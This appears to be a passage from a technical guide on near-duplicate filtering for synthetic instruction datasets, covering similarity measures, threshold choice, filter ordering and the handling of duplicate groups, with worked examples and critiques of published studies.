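Frias also tested a filter from LangChain, a library for building AI applications, that removes a document as redundant when its cosine similarity to another exceeds 0.95. The filter dropped the document contradicting the original in 20–90% of cases, depending on the encoder and task. A developer who copies such a strict threshold can still delete an instruction that asks for the opposite of another.

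At least some encoders contain information about negation. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but restate it by changing most of the words, so a test built from such examples can't separate meaning from wording. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two best of nine encoder configurations scored the paraphrase higher 79–90% of the time. The encoder in the deployed system did no better than chance on the broader matched test. These sets were small, with ten pairs of each type per task, and one person labelled them.

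Real pools aren't matched in this way, which makes a duplicate filter's task harder. Frias tried to correct for word overlap by combining it with cosine similarity in a single rule. The rule reached 75% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and altered rewrites) on one set of instructions but only 53% on a set written separately.

Changing the encoder may work better. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trains encoders further on contrasting sentences generated by a language model. Further training could make the encoder worse at finding texts on the same topic, so Cao instead gives more weight to the parts of the vector that respond to negation, and only for tasks where negation matters. Both approaches are promising for duplicate filters, but a developer would need to test them on pairs of instructions.

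#### Lexical and embedding measures side by side

*SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) compared lexical and embedding measures on long documents. In one test, a measure had to score a harmless edit, such as a typo or synonym, above a summary of the document, and the summary above an edit that changed the meaning. The best measure, a count of character edits, ordered all three correctly for 33% of documents. The best encoder scored 32%, ROUGE 18%, Jaccard similarity 16% and the worst encoder 1%. The test is very demanding because a document with one negated sentence still shares much more with the original than a summary does. The low scores probably exaggerate the problem for short instructions.

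Another test measured how steadily each score fell as the researchers inserted irrelevant text or cut parts out. Jaccard similarity scored 0.91 out of 1 and ROUGE 0.88, while the best encoders scored 0.79. So a lexical measure may better indicate how much a developer or model has added to an instruction, although it doesn't distinguish an important condition from padding.

### The same solution under a different story

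Two problems can need the same algorithm even though their wording and subjects differ. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an example from competitive programming in *Beyond the Surface*. One problem asks for the most expensive gift within a budget, and another asks for the strongest energy crystal that a spaceship's reactor can safely take. Both require finding the largest value below a limit in a sorted list. A third problem also involves gifts and a budget, but it asks for the set of gifts with the highest total price, which needs a different algorithm. All three deduplication methods would tend to match the two gift problems and miss the match between the first gift problem and the spaceship problem.

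Zhang and colleagues had a language model rewrite programming problems with new stories but the same solutions, then measured how often a search returned one of the rewrites first. A word-matching method succeeded 13% of the time, and two ordinary encoders succeeded 4% and 10% of the time. An encoder they trained on such rewrites reached 68%. That training probably gave it an advantage, since the test used rewrites of the same kind. The ordinary encoders were also old.

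In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, a newer and much larger encoder still often ranked other problems above true duplicates. For 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, the encoder's 100 closest matches in at least one training dataset included a true duplicate, but the single closest match was a duplicate for only 28%. A similarity threshold low enough to delete the duplicate would also delete the problems ranked above it.

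Some developers will want to keep such pairs. Recognising a familiar method in an unfamiliar story is a large part of competitive programming, and varied stories give a model practice at it.

### Are slot variants useful practice or waste?

The strongest reason to keep slot variants is that each may have its own answer. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) studies factual recall and removes test questions that ask for the same fact as a training question. It counts two questions as distinct if they ask for different facts about the same person or place, or if they have the same answer but are about different subjects. All 119 questions about Colombian municipalities would count as distinct under this rule.

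*SimpleQA Verified* nevertheless treats them as a problem. The questions made up 2.7% of the original test, so a model's knowledge of one narrow subject had an outsized effect on its score. The two projects don't really contradict each other, because *SimpleQA Verified* was meant to be a balanced test, while the other project was checking whether a model had already seen a fact.

The main argument for deleting variants from training data is that they use up a limited budget. *CuraWeb* found that models with 3 billion parameters scored lower without the embedding filter, and attributes the drop to templated pages. But the filter also removed other redundant pages, such as copies of the same page from different dates, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of templates.

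*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* comes closer to a direct test. Its researchers trained a model on rewritten versions of half of a benchmark's questions and tested it on the other half. The results varied by task:

- On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form, accuracy on the unseen half rose from 66% to 86–88%. Exact copies worked just as well as rewritten versions, and scores on a related test stayed flat, though the model was near chance on that test throughout.
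- On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, shuffling the clues and swapping the categories (for example, shapes for colours) left accuracy on the unseen half at 37%. Adding paraphrases to these changes lowered it to 28%.
- On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, rewritten versions raised accuracy on the unseen half by 7 percentage points, compared with 2 for exact copies. They also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55% to 67%.

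In a further experiment on MuSR, the researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with rewritten puzzles. After ten passes through the data, each of three models was 10 to 11 points more accurate on the unseen puzzles than when trained without the rewritten ones. Variants can therefore be more useful than ordinary examples if the developer cares about that particular task. The evidence that they help with other tasks is weaker and comes mainly from programming. None of these experiments varied the number of slot variants per instruction, which a developer has to choose.

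Another variant is most worth keeping when a model could learn something from it that it couldn't learn from those already in the pool. Another municipality adds a new fact, and another company name gives a function-calling model practice at extracting names. Another frightened character adds a new topic but little else, so a few stories like (1) and (3) are probably enough. A similarity threshold can't be set to keep only a few, because it treats the second variant and the five-hundredth alike. A developer who wants only a few should group instructions by frame and limit the size of each group, as *CUA-Gym* does with its limit of three per application.

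## Setting the threshold

A lower threshold causes more wrong deletions. It also costs more, because the developer has to pay to generate replacements for everything the filter removes. Published thresholds are a poor guide to the right setting, because the same number can be strict for one pool of instructions and lenient for another.

### The cost of a stricter filter

The number of instructions a developer has to generate for each one kept is 1 divided by the yield, which is 1.25 at a yield of 80%, 2 at 50% and 5 at 20%.

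*SeDi-Instruct* measured how many generated instructions are lost to a ROUGE-L filter. With Self-Instruct's method and its threshold of 0.7, the researchers had to generate about 24,000 instructions to keep 10,000. Their own method, with a threshold of 0.85, needed 36% fewer calls to the generating model to keep the same number. That reduction roughly fits their estimate that the filter removes about half of the instructions at 0.7 and a fifth at 0.85. At those rates, keeping 10,000 would mean generating 20,000 instructions at 0.7 and 12,500 at 0.85, which is 37.5% fewer.

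Loosening the threshold saves little money when generation is cheap. The researchers paid $1.50 per million tokens. If an instruction with its input and output takes 200 tokens, the 14,000 rejected ones cost about $4, plus the cost of the prompts. A developer who uses a much more expensive model, or generates long worked solutions before filtering, has a stronger reason to loosen the threshold.

The yield also depends on the seeds. *SeDi-Instruct* scores each seed by the share of instructions generated from prompts containing it that pass the filter. A seed about sorting a list and one about writing a regular expression each scored 0.62, while one about explaining a natural phenomenon scored 0.81. A single threshold can therefore shift the pool away from narrow technical tasks, which offer fewer ways to phrase a request. A developer can detect this by calculating the yield for each type of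 task.

### Results with a looser threshold

*SeDi-Instruct* tries to limit the harm from the extra near-duplicates by spreading them out during training. A model trains on one small batch of examples at a time, and here each batch held 16. The method forms the batches as follows:

1. Turn each instruction into a vector and reduce the vector to four numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most.
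2. Group the instructions by whether each of the four numbers is positive or negative, which gives 2⁴ = 16 groups.
3. Fill each batch with one instruction from every group.

Samples (1) and (2) would probably fall in the same group and so go into different batches. But the model still trains on both, so balancing the batches doesn't fix a missed duplicate. The groups may also differ in size, and then the small ones run out first.

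The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on 30,164 instructions from each method and reported that theirs was 5.2% more accurate on average. The scores on the four tests were as follows:

| Test | Self-Instruct | SeDi-Instruct | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (win rate against GPT-4) | 4.6 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 17.4% |
| MMLU | 56.5 | 56.6 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| HellaSwag | 55.7 | 56.1 | 0.4 | 0.7% |
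| ARC | 67.7 | 69.3 | 1.6 | 2.4% |

The average score rose from 46.1 to 46.9, an increase of only 1.6%. The 5.2% figure matches the mean of the four relative gains, and most of it comes from AlpacaEval, where the starting score was so low that a small gain is a large percentage increase. Without AlpacaEval, the mean relative gain is 1.1%.

A second comparison, with instructions generated by Llama-3-8B-Instruct instead of GPT-3.5, favoured the new method more. The new method scored 1.6 to 2.7 points higher on all four tests.

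Neither comparison isolates the effect of the threshold, because the new method also changes the batches and the seeds. During training, it adds seeds from the batches that produce the largest updates to the model and drops seeds whose output the filter often rejects. Any of these changes could explain the gains, and the new seeds could also account for part of the 36% saving. The results suggest that a threshold of 0.85 is workable as part of this system, but showing that it is better than 0.7 would require changing only the threshold.

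### Why a larger pool has a lower yield

*SeDi-Instruct* found that the filter discarded a growing share of instructions as the pool grew. A simple model shows why. Suppose a new instruction has a probability *p* of scoring above the threshold against any one kept instruction, and that these matches are independent. If the pool holds *K* instructions, the new one survives with probability

(1 − *p*)^*K*.

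Suppose a new instruction has a probability *p* = 1/10,000 of matching any given kept instruction, and that matches are independent. Its chance of surviving the filter is then 90% when the pool holds 1,000 instructions, 37% at 10,000 and under 1% at 50,000. Real yields fall more slowly because matches aren't independent. A common request matches many kept instructions, while an unusual one may match none at any pool size.

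*DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compares ways of preparing web text for training, measured the decline on pools of different sizes. Its filter uses a Bloom filter, a compact record of every run of 13 tokens it has processed, and deletes a paragraph or page if more than 80% of its runs are already in the record. The first two columns below come from the paper. The other two are derived from them and are approximate.

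| Pool (billions of tokens) | Share removed | Tokens kept (billions) | Yield of the latest addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 114 | 29% | 81 | 71% |
| 227 | 35% | 148 | 59% |
| 341 | 40% | 205 | 50% |
| 455 | 43% | 259 | 48% |
| 569 | 46% | 307 | 42% |

The last column matters most to a developer deciding whether to generate more, because the latest text had a yield of only 42%, compared with 54% overall.

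The threshold made much less difference than the size of the pool. On the 341-billion-token pool, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.99 reduced the share removed only from 40% to 36%. This probably doesn't apply to generated instructions, which have many partial matches. In *SeDi-Instruct*, a much smaller change in the threshold reduced the share removed from half to a fifth.

Splitting the pool into parts, or shards, and filtering each separately removes less data, whereas enlarging the pool removes more. In one *DataComp-LM* test, the projected yield was 3.9 trillion tokens with 32 shards and 1.3 trillion with one. The developers therefore treated the number of shards as another way to control how much the filter removes.

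The reason is that copies in different shards never meet. If a filter keeps one copy per shard, and *C* copies fall at random into *N* shards, the expected number that survive is

*N*(1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*C*).

With ten shards, a text with five copies keeps about four of them, but a text with 100 keeps at most ten. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) analyses a harsher filter that keeps a copy only if it is alone in its shard. With *N* shards and *C* copies, each copy survives with probability (1 − 1/*N*)^(*C* − 1). For ten shards, this is 90% if a text has two copies and 14% if it has 20. A text with 100 copies would almost certainly lose all of them, so this rule is a bad choice for popular instructions.

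A threshold that looks right on a pilot of 5,000 instructions will usually delete a larger share of 50,000, because the larger pool contains more repetition. The extra deletions aren't necessarily a mistake, but a developer who budgets for generation using the pilot's yield will run out of money before collecting enough instructions.

### Published thresholds

Published thresholds range from 0.3 to 0.95. *Infinity Instruct* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025), a collection of about 9 million instructions, used the lowest. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023), a study of mixtures of training text, used 0.8, as did several other projects with quite different measures.

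| Source | Measure | Encoder or unit | Text compared | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Self-Instruct* | ROUGE-L | Words | Generated instructions | 0.7 |
| *WorldGPT* | ROUGE-L | Words | Instructions involving images, video and audio | 0.8 |
| *SeDi-Instruct* | ROUGE-L | Words | Generated instructions | 0.85 |
| Yuan and colleagues | MinHash | Words, shingle length not given | Generated questions | 0.55 |
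| Fan and colleagues | MinHash | Words, shingle length not given | Textbook questions | 0.6 |
| *DataComp-LM* | MinHash | 5 tokens | Web pages | 0.8 |
| *SlimPajama-DC* | MinHash | 13-grams | Web pages, code and other text | 0.8 |
| *CuratorKIT* (default) | MinHash | 3 characters | Training examples | 0.85 |
| *Eye of Judgement* | Cosine | gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | Russian instructions of the same task type | 0.8 |
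| *Fine-T2I* | Cosine | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Prompts for image generators | 0.8 |
| LangChain's redundancy filter | Cosine | Chosen by the user | Documents | 0.95 |
| Li and colleagues | "Cosine similarity" | BGE | Instructions and benchmark questions | 0.3 |

These numbers can't be compared between measures. Samples (1) and (2) score 0.92 with ROUGE-L, 0.77 with three-character shingles and 0.54 with three-word shingles, so a threshold of 0.7 deletes (2) under the first two measures but not the third.

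For MinHash, shingle length matters too. If widely spaced words in a 500-word page are replaced, its Jaccard similarity to the original stays above 0.8 for up to 11 replacements with five-word shingles, but for only four with 13-word shingles. If the 13-grams in *SlimPajama-DC* are runs of words, its threshold of 0.8 therefore requires a much closer match than the same threshold in *DataComp-LM*.

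Tacheny's comparison showed that the encoder matters most when setting a threshold for cosine similarity. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, GiliGold posted scores from an encoder that gave 0.84 even to "glass" and "smelly".

Some projects also combine several scores into one. *SciLitLLM* (2024), which generated questions and answers about scientific papers, multiplied the similarity of two questions by the similarity of their answers. It based these similarities on Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. If both similarities are 0.8, the product is 0.64, so a threshold taken from a filter that compares only questions could be too high to catch the pair.

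*DataComp-LM* set its Bloom filter's threshold at 0.8 partly because that value is conventional for MinHash filters, although MinHash compares two pages with each other and the Bloom filter compares one page with everything processed so far. The paper also reports that 0.8 kept the median page length closest to the unfiltered pool's 451 tokens. But the median was 456 at 0.8 and 446 at 0.9, so both thresholds were equally close.

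#### Is the 0.3 in *Infinity Instruct* a similarity or a distance?

Li and colleagues write that they computed cosine similarity with a BGE encoder and confirmed a threshold of 0.3 by hand. Applied as described, this filter would delete almost everything. According to BAAI's documentation for *bge-large-en-v1.5*, scores from the original BGE models lie roughly between 0.6 and 1. Version 1.5 spreads them out more, but even for short Reddit comments, similarity scores averaged well above 0.3 in Liu and Shu's test with BGE.

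The 0.3 threshold is more likely to be a distance, where lower values mean more similar texts. Cosine distance is usually 1 minus cosine similarity, so 0.3 would mean a similarity of 0.7. It could also be the straight-line distance *d* between two vectors of length 1, where *d*² = 2 − 2cos, and 0.3 would then mean a similarity of about 0.955. The two readings would produce very different datasets, so anyone copying the filter should check the published code first. BAAI recommends choosing a similarity threshold based on the scores in one's own data, and suggests values such as 0.8, 0.85 or 0.9.

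### Labelling pairs from each similarity band

The most direct way to set a threshold is to have people judge a sample of pairs. The procedure has five steps:

1. For each instruction, find the most similar earlier one and record the score.
2. Sort the instructions into bands by this score.
3. Draw about 100 from each band, shuffle them and hide the scores. Have someone mark each pair as duplicate or distinct, using a written rule such as whether a good response to one would also suit the other.
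4. Multiply the share of duplicates in each band by the number of instructions in it.
5. For each possible threshold, add up the distinct instructions above it (wrong deletions) and the duplicates below it (missed duplicates).

Here is an example with invented numbers for a pool of 20,000 instructions:

| Highest similarity | Instructions | Duplicates among 100 labelled | Estimated duplicates | Estimated distinct |
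|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1 | 2,000 | 96 | 1,920 | 80 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 2,500 | 80 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 3,000 | 50 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 4,000 | 20 | 800 | 3,200 |
| Below 0.80 | 8,500 | 2 | 170 | 8,330 |

These estimates lead to the following errors at each threshold, again invented:

| Threshold | Deleted | Wrong deletions | Missed duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2,000 | 80 | 4,470 |
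| 0.90 | 4,500 | 580 | 2,470 |
| 0.85 | 7,500 | 2,080 | 970 |
| 0.80 | 11,500 | 5,280 | 170 |

The right choice depends on how much each error costs. Let a wrong deletion cost *w* and a missed duplicate cost *m*. Deleting a band in which a share *q* are duplicates saves *qm* per instruction and costs (1 − *q*)*w*, so it is worthwhile if

*q* > *w* / (*w* + *m*).

If a wrong deletion is twice as bad as a missed duplicate, *q* has to be above 67%, and the best threshold in the example is 0.90. If a missed duplicate is twice as bad as a wrong deletion, *q* only has to be above 33%, and the best threshold is 0.85.

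Researchers often use the F1 score instead, which combines precision (the share of deleted items that are duplicates) and recall (the share of duplicates that the filter deletes). *LSHBloom* (2024) tuned several deduplication methods on a synthetic benchmark of 50,000 scientific documents and compared their F1 scores. In the invented example, F1 is 0.72 at a threshold of 0.90, 0.78 at 0.85 and 0.70 at 0.80, so 0.85 scores best. But F1 doesn't account for how much each kind of error matters to the developer, and a synthetic benchmark only tests the kinds of duplicates its makers put in. *LSHBloom* calls for benchmarks with more varied duplication.

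The estimate for the lowest band is the least reliable. Two duplicates among 100 labelled pairs are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%, so the band could contain between 20 and 600 duplicates. Labelling more pairs there helps because the band is so large. The estimates also don't account for the order of deletions in a greedy filter, which may already have deleted the earlier instruction in a pair, so the later one might survive.

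If labelling shows about the same share of duplicates in every band, no threshold will work, because the measure isn't separating duplicates from distinct instructions. The developer should then change it.

### Comparing with expert-written instructions

Instructions written by experts offer a different reference point, since they show how similar two useful instructions of the same type normally are. *Eye of Judgement* used this idea to filter Russian instructions, with the 2,100 expert-written instructions in its benchmark, POLLUX, as the reference. Its filter works within each task type and has four main steps:

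1. Delete generated instructions with a cosine similarity above 0.8.
2. Delete those with a chrF score above 0.8. This score measures how many short runs of characters two texts share.
3. Compute both scores for every pair of expert-written instructions, and take the 95th percentile of each as a threshold for that task type.
4. If a remaining generated instruction exceeds either threshold, ask a language model whether it is a duplicate, and delete it if so.

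Separate thresholds for different tasks make sense because some tasks naturally repeat more wording. On a measure of how often runs of six or more words recur, the expert-written instructions scored 33.6 for writing code and 0 for creative brainstorming.

However, the 95th percentile would be far too strict as a rule for deletion, because 5% of the expert pairs exceed it by definition. Suppose a task type has 700 generated instructions that are exactly as varied as the experts' work. Each would have a similarity above the threshold with about 35 others, so a greedy filter would delete most of them. *Eye of Judgement* avoids this by using the percentile only to decide which instructions the language model should check.

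A developer who can't afford a language model for this step could instead measure how similar each expert-written instruction is to its closest match among the others, and set the threshold near the top of those values. The expert-written and generated sets should be similar in size, because the highest similarity tends to rise as a set grows.

The filter also treats instructions with a chrF score below 0.3 as original. If this exempts them from the last step, a paraphrase with little shared wording could pass even when its cosine similarity is high.

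The pool shrank from 78,000 instructions to 26,000, partly because a separate rule removed instructions with more than 5% non-Russian tokens. *Eye of Judgement* concludes that the filtering made the instructions much more diverse. However, the average cosine distance between instructions fell from 0.380 to 0.349, which suggests they became less diverse. The average for the experts' instructions was 0.374. Removing text in other languages might explain the fall, or the figures might be similarities mislabelled as distances.

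### Choosing a target size

Sometimes the budget fixes the number of instructions, and the developer only needs the threshold that produces it. Abbas and colleagues set the threshold for SemDeDup, the clustered embedding filter, in this way:

1. Divide the data into clusters and take a random 10% of them.
2. Run the filter on these clusters at two different thresholds and record the share kept each time.
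3. Draw a straight line between the two results and read off the threshold that should give the target size.

This works because the share of instructions kept changed almost linearly with the threshold on both of their datasets. Suppose a developer wants to keep 40,000 of 60,000 instructions, or 67%. If a threshold of 0.95 keeps 82% of the sample and 0.85 keeps 52%, interpolating between them gives a threshold of about 0.90. The developer can then test 0.90 on the sample and adjust it if needed.

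A sample used to test thresholds has to consist of whole clusters. A random 10% of the instructions would contain only about 1% of the duplicate pairs, because both members of a pair have to be in the sample, so the filter would delete a much smaller share of the sample than of the full pool. If the pool is small enough to compare every pair, a developer can skip sampling, store the high similarity scores once, and rerun the greedy filter at several thresholds.

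Reaching a target size doesn't mean that the deleted instructions were duplicates. Abbas and colleagues found that half of the images in LAION had a duplicate at a cosine similarity of 0.97, so they could remove many images even with a strict threshold. In a varied pool, reaching the same target would mean deleting many distinct instructions. Reading some pairs that score just above the chosen threshold can show whether this is happening. If most of the pairs are distinct, taking a random sample of the pool may be a better way to reach the target.

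### Training on several settings

The other procedures rely on a person's or a model's idea of a duplicate, which may not match what helps the trained model. Testing that directly takes four steps:

1. Choose a few thresholds that remove clearly different amounts.
2. Filter the same generated instructions at each threshold, keeping the seeds, prompts and batch construction the same.
3. Train the same model on each version, at least two or three times with different random seeds.
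4. Compare the models on tests that played no part in choosing the threshold.

The developer also has to decide whether to compare training sets of equal size. *SeDi-Instruct* trained on the same number of instructions from each method, which tests whether one set is better per instruction. A developer who can generate only a fixed number of instructions should instead compare all those that remain after filtering. Of 24,000 generated instructions, about 10,000 would remain at a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.7 and 19,000 at 0.85. The larger set might train a better model even if its average instruction is less useful.

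Repeated runs are important because the differences are often small. In one *DataComp-LM* comparison, a one-point gap between two filters was within the variation from sampling the data and training the model. *SeDi-Instruct*'s gains on MMLU and HellaSwag with GPT-3.5 were under one point, although the tests and models differ. Since several training runs cost far more than a few hundred labels, it makes sense to label pairs first and then train only on data filtered at the two or three most promising thresholds.

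## Ordering the filters and deciding what to do with duplicates

A developer can run several filters in sequence so that each catches duplicates the others miss. But their wrong deletions can also add up, because a later filter can't restore what an earlier one removed.

### Choosing the fields to compare

The developer first has to decide which parts of each example to compare. In CuratorKIT, the toolkit by Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), these parts depend on the task type. Its exact-match filter compares the instruction and response together for ordinary instruction data, and includes both responses for preference data, which pairs each instruction with a better and a worse response.

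The choice of which fields to compare matters even for exact matching. Suppose a model writes the same *Pride and Prejudice* request 267 times, with a different response each time. A filter that compares the instruction and response together would keep all 267 examples, while one that compares only the instruction and its input would keep one. Leaving out the response is usually better for a generated pool, unless the developer wants several responses to each request.

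Short answers are safer to include in the embedded text than long ones. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), which generates multiple-choice questions from textbook chapters, embeds each question with its correct answer and leaves out the wrong options. The answer helps separate similar questions and is too short to dominate the vector the way a 200-word response would.

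### From cheap stages to expensive ones

The usual order is exact matching, MinHash, embeddings and then a language model that judges the remaining doubtful pairs. The table gives rough computing times for 100,000 instructions of 16 words (about 20 tokens) each. They are based on the earlier assumptions of a million hashes a second on a processor and 10 trillion operations a second on a graphics processor. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads.

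| Stage | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 100,000 hashes | Under a second |
| MinHash, 112 hashes per instruction | 157 million hash values | Just under three minutes |
| Embeddings, 308-million-parameter encoder | 2 million tokens, then 5 billion comparisons | About two minutes |
| Judgement by a 27-billion-parameter model | 10,000 pairs, at 300 tokens each | About four and a half hours |

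Judging all 5 billion pairs with the large model would take more than 250 years, so the cheaper stages have to select the pairs.

MinHash saves little time at this scale because it takes about as long as the embedding stage. A developer with a graphics processor can go straight from exact matching to embeddings. The savings are much larger for web data. *CuraWeb* started with 184.9 billion pages, and exact matching reduced them to 41.4 billion. Quality filters then left 23.3 billion and MinHash left 8.0 billion, so the semantic filter processed only about 4% of the original pages.

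Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DECOMPOSERL*, filtered factual claims from 14 collections in two passes and used them to train a fact-checking model. They ran MinHash at a Jaccard threshold of 0.7, then a greedy embedding filter at a cosine threshold of 0.70 to catch the paraphrases that MinHash misses. The cosine threshold seems too low for this data, because a claim and its negation would probably score above 0.70 and the filter would then drop one of them. A fact-checking model needs to be trained on both, since one is true and the other is false.

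They also removed training claims that resembled test claims, but raised the cosine threshold to 0.90 for this step. A missed match does more harm there, so a lower threshold would have been safer.

Any stage that deletes instructions should make very few wrong deletions. If a ROUGE-L filter removes (6), the model that could have recognised it as the opposite of (5) never receives it. *Fine-T2I* skipped the lexical stage for a similar reason. A safer design lets exact matching delete instructions, while MinHash and embeddings only flag pairs for the model to judge. On the six samples, it would work as follows:

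1. Exact matching finds no copies.
2. MinHash with three-word shingles and a threshold of 0.5 flags (1) and (2), provided that banding catches the pair.
3. An embedding filter with a low enough threshold flags (1) with (3), (1) with (4), and (5) with (6).
4. The model applies the rule that two instructions are duplicates if a good response to one would suit the other. If it judges correctly, it deletes (2) and (4) and keeps the rest.

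This leaves (1), (3), (5) and (6). That is the right result for a developer who wants to keep the robot story, and no ROUGE-L or MinHash threshold can produce it.

### Asking a model about flagged pairs

In *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks*, Abed, Lukic and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check likely duplicates while building a dataset of nearly 800,000 programming examples. They embedded the instructions with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and flagged pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.90. They then used Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open model from Google, to check whether the two tasks in each pair were functionally identical, because similar text can describe different tasks, such as two sorting problems with different constraints.

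The model can prevent wrong deletions among the flagged pairs, but it can't find paraphrases that score below 0.90. *Eye of Judgement* instead deletes instructions with a cosine above 0.8 outright and uses a model to check only the less similar ones. Its model can therefore find paraphrases but can't prevent the deletion of an instruction like (6).

Using two thresholds avoids most of both problems. By default, CuratorKIT's filter for toxic text accepts text that a small classifier scores below 0.1 and rejects text that scores above 0.5, and the developer can have a language model judge the rest. *SemHash-LLM* (Fang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to duplicate documents and sends about 3% of candidate pairs to a model.

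The invented pool of 20,000 instructions from the discussion of thresholds shows how much this could help. Suppose the developer deletes everything above 0.95, keeps everything below 0.80, and has a model compare each instruction in between with its closest earlier match. Suppose also that the model correctly identifies 90% of the duplicates and 90% of the distinct instructions.

| Method | Model calls | Wrong deletions | Missed duplicates |
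|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold of 0.90 | 0 | 580 | 2,470 |
| Single threshold of 0.85 | 0 | 2,080 | 970 |
| Model judges 0.80 to 0.95 | 9,500 | 600 | 600 |

Even this imperfect model performs better overall than either single threshold. The developer can measure a real model's accuracy on the pairs people labelled when setting the threshold.

The model also needs a precise definition of a duplicate. *Beyond Reasoning* retrieves up to ten similar training questions for each test question, then uses Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge whether any targets exactly the same fact. The prompt includes rules for questions that share only a subject or an answer. A prompt for instructions should likewise include rules for slot variants, changed numbers and added conditions, since "are these duplicates?" doesn't specify which differences matter.

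### Greedy filtering and merging chains

After finding the duplicate pairs, the developer still has to decide which instructions to delete. At a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.8, instruction (1) matches both (2) and (3), but (2) and (3) don't match each other because they score only 0.75.

| Method | Instructions kept |
|---|---|
| Greedy filter, order (1), (2), (3) | (1) |
| Greedy filter, order (2), (3), (1) | (2) and (3) |
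| Chain merging, any order | One of the three |

The greedy filter keeps one instruction if (1) comes first and two in the other four possible orders.

Chain merging treats every match as a link and puts all connected instructions in one group. The usual algorithm, union-find, starts with each instruction in its own group, then joins the groups of each matching pair. The developer keeps one instruction from each final group. Abed and colleagues used this method. The groups don't depend on the order of the instructions, but two members of a group can be quite different.

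*Evolution of a Web-Scale Near Duplicate Image Detection System* (2022) illustrates the problem with a series of pictures in which a cat gradually turns into a dog. Each picture is a near-duplicate of the next, but the first and last show different animals. Jaccard similarity can only fall so fast along such a chain, because the distance 1 − *J* obeys the triangle inequality. A link with *J* = 0.9 adds at most 0.1 to the distance, so after five such links the two ends are only guaranteed a similarity of 0.5.

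Combining different kinds of links can make the groups much larger. Zheng and Xu (2026), in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, studied six collections of procedural texts, such as repair guides. They linked passages with nearly the same wording, then passages from the same document, and then used both kinds of links together. In a collection of 31,602 passages from government-service documents, the largest group held 1.3% of the passages with wording links alone, 1.6% with document links alone, and 98.8% with both.

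Keeping one passage per group would have left 21,476 passages with the wording links alone and only 18 with both kinds of link. This is an extreme case, because two passages from the same document needn't be similar, and only two of the six collections collapsed this way. But a developer who combines MinHash and embedding matches into one set of links should check the size of the largest group before deleting anything.

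There are several ways to limit chaining. *Deduplication in a massive clinical note dataset* (2017) uses one threshold to link documents and another to block merges that would group documents that are too dissimilar. The result again depends on the order of the documents. The image system merges chains first, then splits the groups to correct errors. *UltraData-Code* requires stronger evidence for a link in some programming languages. For Python, two files must agree on three of 17 MinHash bands instead of one.

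For most instruction pools, a greedy filter is the better choice because every instruction it deletes resembles one that it keeps, which chain merging doesn't guarantee. The greedy filter's result depends on the order of the pool, so the developer can sort the preferred instructions first. Human-written seeds could go at the top, followed by examples whose responses have passed the most checks. *UltraData-Code* similarly ranks the files in each group by the popularity of their repository, its creation date and the length of the file.

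### Filtering during or after generation

*Self-Instruct* filters instructions as it generates them and reuses the accepted ones in later prompts, so the filter affects what the model writes next. If the filter accepts 50 instructions asking for dragon stories, more prompts will contain them, and the model will probably write more like them.

Lingo and Chhajer use the kept items to change the prompt more directly. Their method rejects an idea if its cosine similarity to any earlier one exceeds 0.85. Each new prompt lists ideas to avoid (the ten latest and five from the most crowded parts of the pool) and gives the number of ideas in each category. The method also discards ideas that the model itself rates as obvious. It costs about $0.50 per 1,000 candidates.

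Filtering and changing the prompt reportedly work well together but not separately. With the full method, none of the ideas in the last 50 batches were near-duplicates of ideas in the first 50, compared with 5.6% for a fixed prompt. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measure uses the same 0.85 cutoff as the filter, so the full method's result has to be zero when both use the same encoder. Grouping the ideas by meaning provides better evidence. It gave 17 or 18 clusters in every run of the full method and between 2 and 17 with the fixed prompt.

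Telling the model what to avoid doesn't replace a filter. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation* included the questions already accepted from a chapter in later prompts and told the model not to write any question that a reader could solve with the same mental steps as one of those. An embedding filter with a threshold of 0.90 still removed 151 of about 2,000 accepted questions, including 13% of those on corporate finance and 3% of those on machine learning.

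That filter ran at the end, after the pipeline had written and verified every question. At roughly $0.25 per candidate, the deleted questions cost about $36. The waste would be much greater for long worked solutions, so it makes sense to filter instructions before generating their responses.

Filtering after generation lets the developer try several thresholds on the same pool and sort it so that the best examples come first. A filter that runs during generation has to take instructions in the order the model writes them, and a strict one wastes many model calls, as *SeDi-Instruct* found.

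Many developers would do best to filter twice, using a high threshold during generation to remove obvious copies and making a more careful pass at the end. They should also save the rejected instructions. CuratorKIT, by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, writes each one to a file with the reason for its rejection and the stage that rejected it, which makes wrong deletions easier to find.

#### Pools that keep growing

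Developers who add to a pool over months have to compare each new batch with everything already there. CuratorKIT's saved embedding index is enough for this with most instruction pools. If developers change the encoder, they have to re-embed the whole pool, because vectors from different encoders aren't comparable.

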